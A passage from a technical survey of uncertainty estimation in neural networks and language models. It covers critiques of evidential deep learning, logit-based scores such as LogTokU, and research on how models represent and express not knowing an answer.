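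The theorem still allows a network to separate a known coin from an unfamiliar input. With ν at 100, the best output for a familiar fair coin is Dir(51, 51), which has a vacuity of 0.02. The network could give an unfamiliar input a vacuity near 1, but the loss does not constrain its output for such inputs unless training includes examples of them. Otherwise, the output depends on how the network generalises.

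The original squared-error loss also has a fixed target, according to Shen and colleagues, but no closed formula gives it. Their analysis also simplifies the penalty by applying it to all the evidence, whereas Sensoy and colleagues exempt evidence for the correct class. The effect of the original penalty can still be worked out for a fair coin. If the network outputs evidence e for each side and the penalty has its full weight, the average loss is

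0.5 + 0.5 / (2e + 3) + log(1 + e) − e / (1 + e)

This loss is lowest when e is about 0.12, which corresponds to a vacuity of 0.89. Even after a million tosses of a coin known to be fair, the best output would indicate almost complete ignorance, because the loss penalizes evidence for heads as misleading whenever the coin lands tails, and vice versa. An input that always has the same label never incurs this penalty, so more evidence for that label keeps lowering the loss, and the best vacuity approaches zero however few examples there were. Under the original loss, vacuity therefore partly measures random variation in the labels.

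### Vacuity as an energy score

Evidential networks do often detect unfamiliar pictures, and Shen and colleagues explain this by comparing them with energy-based detectors. The energy score of an input is

energy = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Energy is the negative logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 have an energy of −2.41, and logits of 12, 11 and 10 have an energy of −12.41, although softmax gives both sets the same probabilities. A detector treats low energy as a sign of familiarity. One method from 2020 makes that sign more reliable by adding two terms to the cross-entropy loss. The first penalises energy above a set limit on familiar pictures, and the second penalises energy below another limit on unfamiliar ones.

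Evidential training has almost the same aim. It raises the total S on familiar pictures and, if there are examples of unfamiliar ones, lowers it on those. If S is treated as the sum of exponentials, the energy is −log S and the vacuity is K × exp(energy), so vacuity and energy always rank inputs in the same order when the number of classes, K, is fixed.

Two experiments support this interpretation. In tests with CIFAR-10, reducing λ, which makes the target total larger, always improved the detection of unfamiliar pictures. Shen and colleagues also replaced the evidential loss with the squared difference between the logarithms of the network's parameters and those of the target. Detection was about as good, although the new loss was not based on a theory of uncertainty.

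Evidential networks could do well in the early tests despite the flaw in their theory because, as Jürgens and colleagues point out, detection needs only a ranking. If every familiar picture has a vacuity of 0.091 and every unfamiliar one has 0.1, a threshold between the two separates them perfectly, even though neither number measures how much the network knows.

A good ranking is not guaranteed either. PostNet, a version from 2020, estimates how densely each class's training pictures fill the network's internal space and uses this density as evidence. It shares a weakness with OpenMax, which uses distance in a similar way. Shen and colleagues trained PostNet with two internal features so that they could plot the result. The empty regions had high uncertainty, as intended, but the network had mapped unfamiliar pictures to the same places as familiar ones.

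The largest recent comparison, by Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) in *probly*, is also unfavourable. They tested many uncertainty methods on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They let each method reject the pictures it was most uncertain about and measured accuracy on the rest. Both PostNet and the method of Sensoy and colleagues did consistently worse than a single ordinary classifier. They were also among the worst methods at detecting pictures very different from the training data.

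The formula for the fixed target causes a difficulty when there are many classes. If ν stays at 100 while the number of classes, K, rises from 10 to 1,000, the target vacuity of a familiar picture rises from 0.091 to 0.909. Even for a picture whose label is certain, the target probability of the right class falls from 0.918 to 0.092. A developer therefore has to increase ν along with K, and a language model's vocabulary has a hundred times as many entries as ImageNet has classes.

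### Distilling many models into one

Shen and colleagues trace the problem to using a single trained network. Ignorance concerns which of many possible networks is right, and one network's loss contains no information about the others. They instead train many ordinary classifiers and see how much they disagree about each picture. They then use distillation, which means teaching one model to reproduce the behaviour of others, to train one network to output a Dirichlet that fits the classifiers' predictions.

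Ensemble distillation, which Malinin and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains the classifiers on the same data from different random starting points. Shen and colleagues instead trained each classifier on a random 80% of the training pictures, and called this bootstrap distillation. They trained 100 classifiers for each method.

The table shows AUCs for separating CIFAR-10 pictures from four unfamiliar sources, using the spread of each network's Dirichlet as the score. The derivation above gives the best output for the "Log loss" version.

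| Method | House numbers | Clothing | TinyImageNet | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network, 2019 loss | 0.726 | 0.798 | 0.740 | 0.776 |
| Squared-error loss | 0.962 | 0.903 | 0.863 | 0.987 |
| Log loss | 0.975 | 0.936 | 0.874 | 0.988 |
| Ensemble distillation | 0.958 | 0.927 | 0.890 | 0.957 |
| Bootstrap distillation | 0.972 | 0.944 | 0.896 | 0.982 |

Bootstrap distillation detected unfamiliar CIFAR-10 inputs only marginally better than the log loss, as it was ahead on two sources and slightly behind on the other two. Shen and colleagues report a larger advantage with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The Prior Network did worst even though its training included unfamiliar photographs. Shen and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation, a common network component that rescales internal values using averages over a group of pictures. Removing batch normalisation improved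 detection.

The stronger argument for distillation is that the measured ignorance of the bootstrap version fell steadily as the training set grew, which did not happen with any of the single-network losses. The bootstrap version's target changes with the data because classifiers trained on larger samples agree more closely.

The size of the uncertainty is still approximate. Any two of the 80% samples share about four-fifths of their pictures, so the classifiers differ less than they would with fresh training sets. For a simple average, such as the share of heads in a series of coin tosses, the variance across such samples is a quarter of what it would be across fresh sets of the full size. The method also assumes that classifiers disagree about unfamiliar inputs, and Aldomà and colleagues' five networks did not reliably do so. Finally, the distilled network predicts quickly but requires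 training 100 classifiers first, and detection was worse with fewer.

### Revised methods from 2025 and 2026

Some later researchers accept the criticism and reinterpret vacuity. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) agree that vacuity does not fall to zero with unlimited data. They argue that it measures "distributional uncertainty", the spread of the class probabilities for an input once the network's weights are fixed, and that uncertainty about the weights is separate.

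As evidence, they show that vacuity closely follows two other measures of spread, mutual information and variance. But all three are computed from the same Dirichlet and shrink roughly in proportion to 1/S when S is large, so their agreement mostly follows from the formulas and doesn't show whether S is related to what the network has learned. When the researchers corrupted the test images, disagreement among the members of an ensemble followed a different pattern from all three.

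Liu and colleagues also revised the method. The original adds 1 to the evidence for each class, which gives the starting distribution a total strength of K. Their version lets this strength vary with the evidence and adjusts the weight of the penalty during training. They compared it with R-EDL, a 2023 variant in which the developer tunes the starting strength. The scores below are average precision for separating familiar from unfamiliar pictures by vacuity or a similar measure, with standard deviations over several runs.

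| Familiar and unfamiliar pictures | R-EDL | Revised method |
|---|---|---|
| Digits and Japanese characters | 98.7 ± 0.2 | 99.7 ± 0.0 |
| Digits and clothing | 99.3 ± 0.1 | 99.0 ± 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 85.0 ± 1.2 | 92.6 ± 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 87.7 ± 0.3 | 85.4 ± 5.1 |

The revised method performed best in two of the four comparisons, and its results on CIFAR-10 varied a lot between runs. Better detection would not answer the objection that the amount of evidence depends on training settings, because in this version it depends on a schedule rather than on a count of the examples the network was trained on.

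*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) addresses a different fault, which is that evidential networks can stop learning. If all the logits for a training picture are negative, ReLU turns them into zero evidence, the output that stands for "I don't know". A slight change in the logits leaves the evidence at zero, so the gradient is also zero and the network cannot learn from the picture's label.

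They demonstrated this with four handwritten digits. An ordinary classifier quickly learned all four, but an evidential one never got past two because the others had fallen into the region of zero evidence. On CIFAR-100, an evidential network with ReLU and squared error reached only about 36% accuracy, nearly 40 points below softmax. This may also help explain the poor results on ImageNet, although Hofman and colleagues did not test that explanation.

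Pandey and colleagues' solution adds a term to the loss that raises the correct class's logit whenever that logit is negative. They weight the term by the vacuity, so it has its full effect when there is no evidence and fades as evidence accumulates. This lets the network learn from every example, but it does not make the final amount of evidence meaningful. They describe their work as separate from the debate about reliability.

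Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, do without evidential training altogether. They train an ensemble of ordinary softmax classifiers and fit a Dirichlet to their predictions for each input. In its simplest form, with one class whose predicted probability has a mean of m and a variance of v across the ensemble, the total is

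S = m(1 − m) / v − 1

If the classifiers give "cat" an average probability of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, S is 15. With the same average and a standard deviation of 0.02, S is 399, because closer agreement among the classifiers counts as more evidence.

They report that rejecting the pictures with the most spread-out Dirichlets worked at least as well as the evidential methods they tested. They also found that evidential training can fail while calibration error, a common measure, stays low. When the penalty was too strong early in training, one network came to give every class the same probability. Its accuracy fell to chance and its total evidence grew without limit, but its calibration error was small because its confidence was as low as its accuracy.

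Of these three revisions, only the ensemble method ties the total to something that more data can change. As in any ensemble, the classifiers can agree on a wrong answer. The method also loses the main practical advantage of evidential deep learning, which is that each prediction requires running only one network.

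## Reading evidence from a language model's logits

Evidential deep learning needs special training before a network's outputs can serve as evidence. LogTokU, short for "logits-induced token uncertainty", treats the logits of an ordinary language model as evidence without that training. In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the logits of suitable tokens grow as evidence accumulates during training, and that softmax discards this information. They compare a question that appeared three times in training with one that appeared 3,000 times, where both had the same three answers. The model's probabilities for the two questions may be identical, but those for the second are based on far more evidence.

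Ma and colleagues' main example is a request for the name of a president. LLaMA 2's most probable first token had a probability of only 0.377, because the model could name many presidents. Its answer to a question about the future of the universe had a much higher probability, which they attribute to the model having only one hypothesis. They want a score that distinguishes having more than one answer from lacking the knowledge to answer.

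### Two uncertainties from the top logits

At each position, LogTokU takes the K highest logits, α₁ to α_K, and uses them to define a Dirichlet distribution. With α₀ as their sum, the two uncertainties are:

- aleatoric: the sum over the K tokens of (αₖ / α₀) × (ψ(α₀ + 1) − ψ(αₖ + 1))
- epistemic: K / ((α₁ + 1) + … + (α_K + 1))

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The first formula gives the average entropy of the probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet. The second has the form of vacuity and simplifies to 1 / (1 + the average of the top K logits), so a high average counts as knowledge.

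The table applies these formulas to two sets of three logits that differ only by a constant. The softmax probabilities cover just these three tokens.

| | Logits 20, 19, 18 | Logits 5, 4, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability of the first token | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| Total evidence | 57 | 12 |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Dirichlet mean for the first token | 0.35 | 0.42 |

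The epistemic score separates the two cases, as intended. But neither Dirichlet mean matches the model's own 0.665, because the Dirichlet mean is proportional to the logits, while softmax probabilities are proportional to their exponentials. The mismatch grows with the gap between the logits. For two tokens with logits of 20 and 10, softmax gives the first a probability of 0.99995, while the Dirichlet mean is 0.667. The aleatoric score therefore describes a much flatter distribution than the one the model samples from. It also changes when every logit shifts by the same amount, so the method does not fully separate the two uncertainties.

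### Results on questions and tweets

Ma and colleagues first tested the epistemic score on tweets that can express several emotions. The model always named its most probable emotion and used the score to decide whether to add a second, which gained a point if correct and lost one if wrong. Across six LLaMA models, this rule beat one based on entropy by 1.6 to 11.4 points on a scale of 100. The average of the top logits seems to contain useful information. But it also depends on the gaps between the logits, which softmax preserves, so the test does not show that the improvement came from the information softmax discards.

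To score a whole answer, they multiplied the two uncertainties at each token and averaged the products over the least reliable tokens. The table shows AUCs for separating right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA. Answers were marked right or wrong using BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer, in the first two columns of results, and by another language model in the last two.

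| Model | Entropy, BLEURT | LogTokU, BLEURT | Entropy, model as judge | LogTokU, model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.643 | 0.718 | 0.553 | 0.591 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 0.725 | 0.798 | 0.590 | 0.619 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 0.691 | 0.718 | 0.563 | 0.567 |
| LLaMA 3 3B | 0.686 | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.662 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.665 | 0.736 | 0.583 | 0.611 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 0.640 | 0.697 | 0.553 | 0.610 |

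LogTokU beat entropy in every row, but its average lead fell from 0.055 to 0.028 when a language model judged the answers. The lead also depended on which tokens were counted. For LLaMA 2 13B, it was 0.073 with the 25 least reliable tokens and 0.003 with all of them. This weakens the claim that LogTokU removes the need to filter out unimportant tokens, such as commas, because they should register as positions with several good options.

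*Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* independently compares LogTokU with a simpler score, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Across three models and three question sets, LogTokU had the lower AUC in seven of nine cases and averaged 0.640, against 0.685 for log-probability. With Gemma 3 12B, LogTokU did much worse on TriviaQA (0.611 against 0.806) but better on mathematics (0.791 against 0.683).

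The same study gives an example of high logits that came from the prompt rather than from knowledge. When one sentence in the prompt falsely stated that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, Qwen2.5-7B repeated the name, with higher logits than it had given its original answer.

*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which shares authors with the LogTokU paper, also reports mixed results. With Qwen3-32B, LogTokU scored 0.752 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.666 for entropy. On TruthfulQA and a set of biomedical questions, the two methods scored within 0.002 of each other.

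A related method uses logits to detect when a model repeats the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy is zero whenever all the sampled answers agree, so it cannot show whether the repeated answer is correct. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) instead averages the negative logits of the tokens in those answers. On questions where all the answers agreed, this score had AUCs of 0.589 to 0.667, against 0.5 for semantic entropy. But ordinary token probabilities also differ between such questions, and the experiments had no baseline that used them directly, so the gain may not depend on the size of the logits.

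All these tests measure how well a score predicts correct answers. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, point out that uncertainty has no ground truth, so researchers have to evaluate a score against something else. A high AUC would show that LogTokU is useful, but not that its epistemic score measures ignorance.

### Does training store evidence in the logits?

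Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the cross-entropy. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that gradient descent constrains the size of the logits anyway.

They first argue that cross-entropy is an evidential loss plus a remainder that supposedly stops the logits from growing too large. Suppose the first token is correct. For logits of 5, 4 and 3, the evidential loss is 0.916 and the remainder is −0.509. For logits of 20, 19 and 18, they are 1.050 and −0.642. The cross-entropy is 0.408 both times. Any loss can be written as another loss plus the difference between them, and here the difference exactly cancels the effect of the logits' size on the evidential loss.

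The second argument is a theorem that each training step raises the sum of the top K logits. The proof lets the logits move independently, so each one changes by its usual cross-entropy push multiplied by a learning rate, η. If the correct token is among the top K, and those K tokens have a total probability of P, their sum changes by

η × (1 − P)

This is never negative, but it is not a count of examples. Once the top tokens hold 0.999 of the probability, another step adds only 0.001η, so thousands of repetitions may add very little. If the correct token is outside the top K, the sum falls.

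The proof also implies that softmax loses no information. The changes to the logits add up to zero, so the average logit over the whole vocabulary stays constant, and anyone who knew that average could calculate every logit from the probabilities. In a real network the average can change, but the theorem does not establish whether it changes with the model's knowledge.

*Evidential Transformation Network* (Chun, Park and colleagues, 2026) proves that minimising cross-entropy does not determine the total evidence. The proof compares two ways of bringing the loss near zero. The total evidence stays bounded if the correct logit is held at 0 while the others fall towards minus infinity, but it grows without limit if the others are held at 0 while the correct logit rises towards infinity.

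Ma and colleagues concede that LogTokU does not work on distilled models, because these are trained to match a larger model's probabilities and so lose the strength of evidence in their logits. But ordinary training also uses probabilities as targets, with one for the token that came next and zero for the rest. If matching probabilities does not determine how large a distilled model's logits should be, it is unclear why it would do so for the original model.

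### What sets the size of the logits

Each logit is the dot product of the model's final internal vector for the text and an output vector for the token. Developers have a practical reason to keep logits small, because rounding errors in large ones can destabilise training. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, repeat an example with one logit of 128.5 and ten of 128. The first token should have a probability of 0.142, but it gets 0.091 if the computer rounds 128.5 to 128. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) links very large logits to both sudden jumps in the loss and slower divergence.

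Several common controls limit the size:

- Weight decay shrinks the output vectors slightly at every training step.
- Normalisation rescales the final internal vector before the model computes the logits.
- A soft cap, which Gemma 2 uses, replaces each logit l with 30 × tanh(l / 30). A logit of 20 becomes 17.5 and one of 60 becomes 28.9.
- The z-loss adds a penalty of 0.0001 × (log Z)², where Z is the sum that softmax divides by. Several recent models use it, including versions of OLMo. Baichuan 2 penalises the square of the highest logit instead.

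The z-loss penalizes the large logits that LogTokU counts as evidence. If the vocabulary were only the three tokens in the earlier table, the penalty would be 0.042 for logits of 20, 19 and 18 but 0.003 for 5, 4 and 3, although the cross-entropy is the same. If the penalty reached its minimum, log Z would be zero at every position and each logit would equal the logarithm of its token's probability. No logit could then be positive, so a method that counts only positive logits would find no evidence. The energy score, −log Z, would also be zero for every input.

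In practice the penalty is too weak to have that full effect. One can reasonably conjecture that z-loss makes LogTokU less informative, but Stollenwerk and colleagues measured training stability, not uncertainty. Testing the conjecture would require two models that differ only in whether they were trained with z-loss.

Normalisation also weakens an analogy with image classifiers. Vaze and colleagues explain the highest logit's success at detecting unfamiliar pictures by the shorter internal vectors those pictures produce. As Liang and colleagues describe, modern language models normalise the final vector, which removes most differences in length. The vector's direction can still affect the size of the logits, but if that made the highest logit useful in language models, it would need a different explanation.

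Another part of the size comes from the training algorithm. The output vectors tend to share a shift away from zero, which earlier work traced to Adam, a widely used optimiser. The average logit for a text is the dot product of the average output vector and the text's internal vector, so the shift adds the same amount to every logit at that position.

Stollenwerk and colleagues remove the shift by subtracting the average output vector after each training step. This makes the average logit zero but leaves every probability, the loss and all the model's other weights unchanged. If the top three logits are 20, 19 and 18 and the average over the vocabulary is 5, centring turns them into 15, 14 and 13 and raises LogTokU's epistemic uncertainty from 0.050 to 0.067. Both versions of the model make identical predictions and have learned the same facts, so the increase cannot reflect a difference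 in knowledge.

Researchers could also use centring to test LogTokU, by subtracting the average logit at each position and recalculating the AUC. A large drop would mean that the average had helped to identify wrong answers. If the AUC stayed the same, the useful information would be in the gaps between logits, which can also be calculated from the probabilities. Ma and colleagues do not report this comparison.

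### Evidence spread over a large vocabulary

LogTokU keeps only the top K tokens because most of the vocabulary has very low logits, which Ma and colleagues regard as noise. A full Dirichlet would also have a problem with scale. With 128,000 tokens, the usual prior count of one for each, and 40 units of evidence for one of them, that token's mean probability is

(40 + 1) / (128,000 + 40) = 0.0003

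The vacuity is 0.9997, so the model appears to have almost no evidence. In Sensoy and colleagues' example with ten classes, the same 40 units of evidence gave a probability of 0.82. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the favoured token would need about 1.15 million units to reach a probability of 0.9.

With a smaller prior, whose counts for all the tokens add up to one, the same 40 units of evidence give the favoured token a mean probability of 0.976, and the vacuity is 0.024. Whether the model appears ignorant or nearly certain therefore depends on a number the developer chose. Chun and colleagues' method instead learns the prior from data.

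Exponentials of the logits would also give large enough evidence totals, since a logit of 14 gives 1.2 million units, but a logit of 45 would give about 3.5 × 10¹⁹. Because totals this large can make training unstable, Chun and colleagues instead use softplus, a smooth function that is always positive and roughly equals the logit when the logit is large.

### Distilling an ensemble into a Dirichlet

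If ordinary training does not determine the amount of evidence, one could instead train a language model to output it. In *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025) do this with distillation, which Shen and colleagues favoured for image classifiers. They worked with Mistral 7B on four text-classification tasks with two or ten classes, so they avoided the problem of a large vocabulary.

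One of their teachers classifies each text with 10 to 20 different prompts and weights the results. The other, Laplace LoRA, samples many versions of a small set of added weights. The researchers trained two kinds of student from each teacher, both of which need to run only once per text. A softmax student learns the teacher's average probabilities, while a Dirichlet student learns a distribution that fits the individual predictions. The Dirichlet student was 11 to 36 times faster than the prompt ensemble.

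The Dirichlet student was better calibrated than the softmax student on three of the four tasks when the prompt ensemble was the teacher. Its calibration error was 0.042 on Yahoo questions, compared with 0.123 for the softmax student, but 0.097 on YouTube comments, compared with 0.015. The Dirichlet student was better calibrated on only one task when the teacher was Laplace LoRA, which was more accurate than the prompt ensemble.

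The researchers also trained models on Amazon reviews and tested whether the models' uncertainty rose on other kinds of text. The table gives AUCs for separating those texts from Amazon reviews, with the prompt ensemble as teacher.

| Unfamiliar text | Teacher, epistemic | Dirichlet student, epistemic | Dirichlet student, aleatoric | Softmax student, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
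| YouTube comments | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Yahoo questions | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The Dirichlet student detected unfamiliar text well, but its aleatoric score did so at least as well as its epistemic score. If the two scores measured what their names suggest, unfamiliar text should mainly have raised the epistemic one. The Yahoo result is also hard to interpret because that task has ten classes instead of two, which allows higher entropy.

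The student's success on film reviews cannot have come from its teacher, which did slightly worse than guessing. Nemani and colleagues attribute it to side effects of the training and of the Dirichlet output. In another experiment, with Laplace LoRA as teacher, they fixed the total evidence at the same value for every text, so the student's output could no longer indicate more ignorance about one text than another. Calibration improved on two of the four tasks. A Dirichlet output can therefore help calibration even when its total evidence contains no information about the input.

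### Adding an evidential layer to a trained model

The Evidential Transformation Network leaves the language model's weights unchanged. A small added network takes the model's last internal vector as input and produces a distribution over a positive multiplier. The method samples 20 multipliers, multiplies the logits by each one, and uses softplus and the learned prior to convert the results into Dirichlet parameters. Because each positive multiplier scales all the logits equally, their order stays the same and so does the model's accuracy.

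Chun and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B after training the model on two sets of multiple-choice questions, RACE for reading comprehension and OpenBookQA for elementary science. They restricted the model to the tokens A, B, C and D because its large vocabulary would have made the results hard to interpret. They compared the method with alternatives that included an ensemble of three models, Laplace LoRA and several evidential methods.

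The table shows average precision, in per cent. The first two rows show how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, and the last two show how well it separates familiar questions from MMLU questions. The baseline is an ordinary model with further cross-entropy training.

| Test | Baseline, highest probability | New method, highest probability | New method, best evidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
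| Right and wrong answers, RACE | 97.05 | 97.60 | 96.00 |
| Right and wrong answers, OpenBookQA | 96.94 | 97.15 | 94.57 |
| RACE and MMLU | 96.01 | 96.80 | 94.65 |
| OpenBookQA and MMLU | 89.83 | 91.70 | 90.91 |

The new method's highest probability beat its evidence scores in all four tests, and the baseline's highest probability beat them in three. The main benefit seems to come from adjusting the sharpness of the probabilities for each question, not from the extra measure of ignorance. The method also trains toward the same amount of evidence for every labelled example, so it has the same fixed-target problem as other evidential losses.

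### Estimating a closed model's uncertainty from a small one

Most commercial models do not provide their logits. Cui and colleagues therefore train a small open model, LLaMA 3 3B, to imitate a closed one. They collect ten answers to each of 100 prompts, half from the evaluation tasks and half from general conversations. They train a second network to distinguish the small model's answers from the closed model's, and train the small model to produce answers that the second network misclassifies. To score a new answer, they feed it to the small model and apply LogTokU to the resulting logits.

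The table shows AUCs on TruthfulQA. The sampling methods compare several answers from the target model.

| Target model | Best sampling method | LogTokU on the target's own logits | Small model before imitation training | Small model after imitation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 70B | 0.662 | 0.722 | 0.780 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-32B | – | 0.660 | 0.723 | 0.748 |
| GPT-4 | 0.661 | – | 0.778 | 0.808 |

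The small model did better than the sampling methods, but it had most of that advantage before it had seen any of the target's answers. At that stage, its logits could only indicate how plausible an answer was under the small model. That can help detect errors, but it doesn't measure GPT-4's knowledge. A correct but obscure fact could look doubtful simply because the small model had never learned it.

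The results on TriviaQA, which depends more on factual recall, are consistent with this concern. For Qwen3-32B, LogTokU had an AUC of 0.752 with the large model's own logits and 0.694 with the trained small model's logits. The main comparison also leaves out the small model's ordinary token probabilities, which might have detected errors as well as its logits did.

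## What the model knows about its own ignorance, and what makes it say so

One objection to the idea of a missing unknown class is that language models already have one, because they can write "I don't know". Softmax gives that sentence a nonzero probability after every question, but whether it works as an unknown class depends on what that probability measures.

### What the probability of "I don't know" measures

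A base model learns to predict text, so its probability for "I don't know" estimates how often writers would respond that way at that point. That frequency depends on what the writers knew and the conventions they followed, whereas a user wants to know how likely the model is to lack the answer. Quiz websites hardly ever print "I don't know" below a question, so the phrase is improbable there even if the model never learned the answer. Court transcripts often contain it, including in reply to questions the model could answer.

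Kalai and colleagues include "I don't know" answers in their mathematical model of arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. For each question, the training text gives the correct answer with probability α and "I don't know" the rest of the time. Suppose α is 0.9 and a base model hasn't learned a particular birthday. If it copies the general pattern, it writes "I don't know" 10% of the time and spreads the other 90% over the dates of the year, nearly all of them wrong. It also writes "I don't know" 10% of the time for a birthday it has learned.

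Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, found a similar mismatch in a 318-million-parameter model they trained only on Classical Chinese. Its average perplexity was 31 on 92 descriptions of real historical events, 75 on 92 descriptions of invented events, and 133 on 92 descriptions that added a fictional act to a real event, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination and then presenting the art of flying. The model had therefore learned something about who did what, although a true but unusual event might also have a high perplexity.

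Chen and colleagues then sampled 30 to 50 continuations of each test question and counted phrases such as "not known" and "never heard of". These appeared in 8.3% of continuations for familiar questions but only 3.5% for unfamiliar ones. Officials in the old texts often begin with a formula such as "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed answer, so the phrase tends to accompany familiar kinds of question. They call this result only suggestive because the comparison uses seven snapshots from a single training run.

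Later training can bring the two probabilities together. Refusal fine-tuning, for example, makes "I don't know" the target on questions that the model tends to get wrong. Whether the model produces the phrase then depends less on writers' habits and more on what the model has learned, provided that something inside the model distinguishes the questions it tends to get wrong from those it tends to get right.

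### Predicting which questions a model can answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested whether a model could learn to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question from a model with 52 billion parameters. They then added an extra output to the model and trained that output to predict the share of correct answers from the question alone. They called this prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know".

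The table shows how well P(IK) separated questions the model usually answered correctly from the rest, measured by AUC. The broader training covered the first four tasks but not GSM8K.

| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
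| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Some of the ability transferred to new tasks, but calibration often did not. After training on trivia alone, the model gave low P(IK) values to all the story completions, whether or not it could do them.

P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. It was 18% for the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, it rose to 78%, although the training had included no such articles.

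A predictor could do well on these tests by learning which questions are hard for any model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only it answered correctly and 0.408 on questions that only model B answered correctly. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions that only it answered correctly and 0.409 on those that only model A did. The predictions therefore contained some information about the particular model, but the difference was small, at about six percentage points.

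P(IK) also doesn't distinguish knowledge from luck. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of naming a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random would be right about three quarters of the time, so a correct P(IK) would be equally high.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. Without worked examples, this probability was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated. Examples improved calibration, and showing the model five of its sampled answers to the same question helped it judge short answers.

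### Familiar and unfamiliar names

P(IK) needed training, but some models seem to compute a related signal without that training. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal with sparse autoencoders, which express a model's internal vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

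In all four subjects, some directions were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. One of the unknown-name directions was active for "Michael Joordan" and for the film title "20 Angry Men".

The researchers found these directions using autoencoders trained on the base model, then tested them in the version fine-tuned for conversation. Adding the unknown-name direction made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have connected refusal to a signal the base model already had.

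This evidence has limits. The added vectors were about twice as long as the model's own internal vectors, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The signal also had little influence on what the model said about its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "Yes" even for names it didn't know. Another direction separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.732.

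In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a fuller mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In conversations, a group of internal features that promote refusals appears to be active by default, and features for familiar names suppress it. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers basketball. Asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it answers that it can find no record of him. Without the conversation format, the model completes a sentence about Batkin's sport with "pickleball". When the researchers activated the features for known answers, the model named a sport for Batkin in conversation too.

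The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The familiar-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough produced a refusal. The account is also incomplete, because activating the unknown-name features alone did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

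*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that recognising an entity seems to be separate from retrieving facts about it. Similarly, a person might recognise an actor's name but not recall any of their films. A model could therefore give sensible answers about its knowledge without inspecting that knowledge.

Errors about familiar names are generally harder to detect. Cheang and colleagues tested detectors that use internal states and confidence on LLaMA 3 8B. The detectors separated correct answers from unassociated errors with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but the AUCs were only 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors, which are wrong answers linked to the subject, such as Chicago as Obama's birthplace. Associated errors rose from 1% of all answers for the least popular subjects to 14% for the most popular, while unassociated errors fell from 94% to 34%. A detector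 that works well on obscure names may therefore miss many of the errors people encounter.

### From an internal signal to an answer

A signal inside a model doesn't have to affect its answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A linear probe on its internal vectors separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964.

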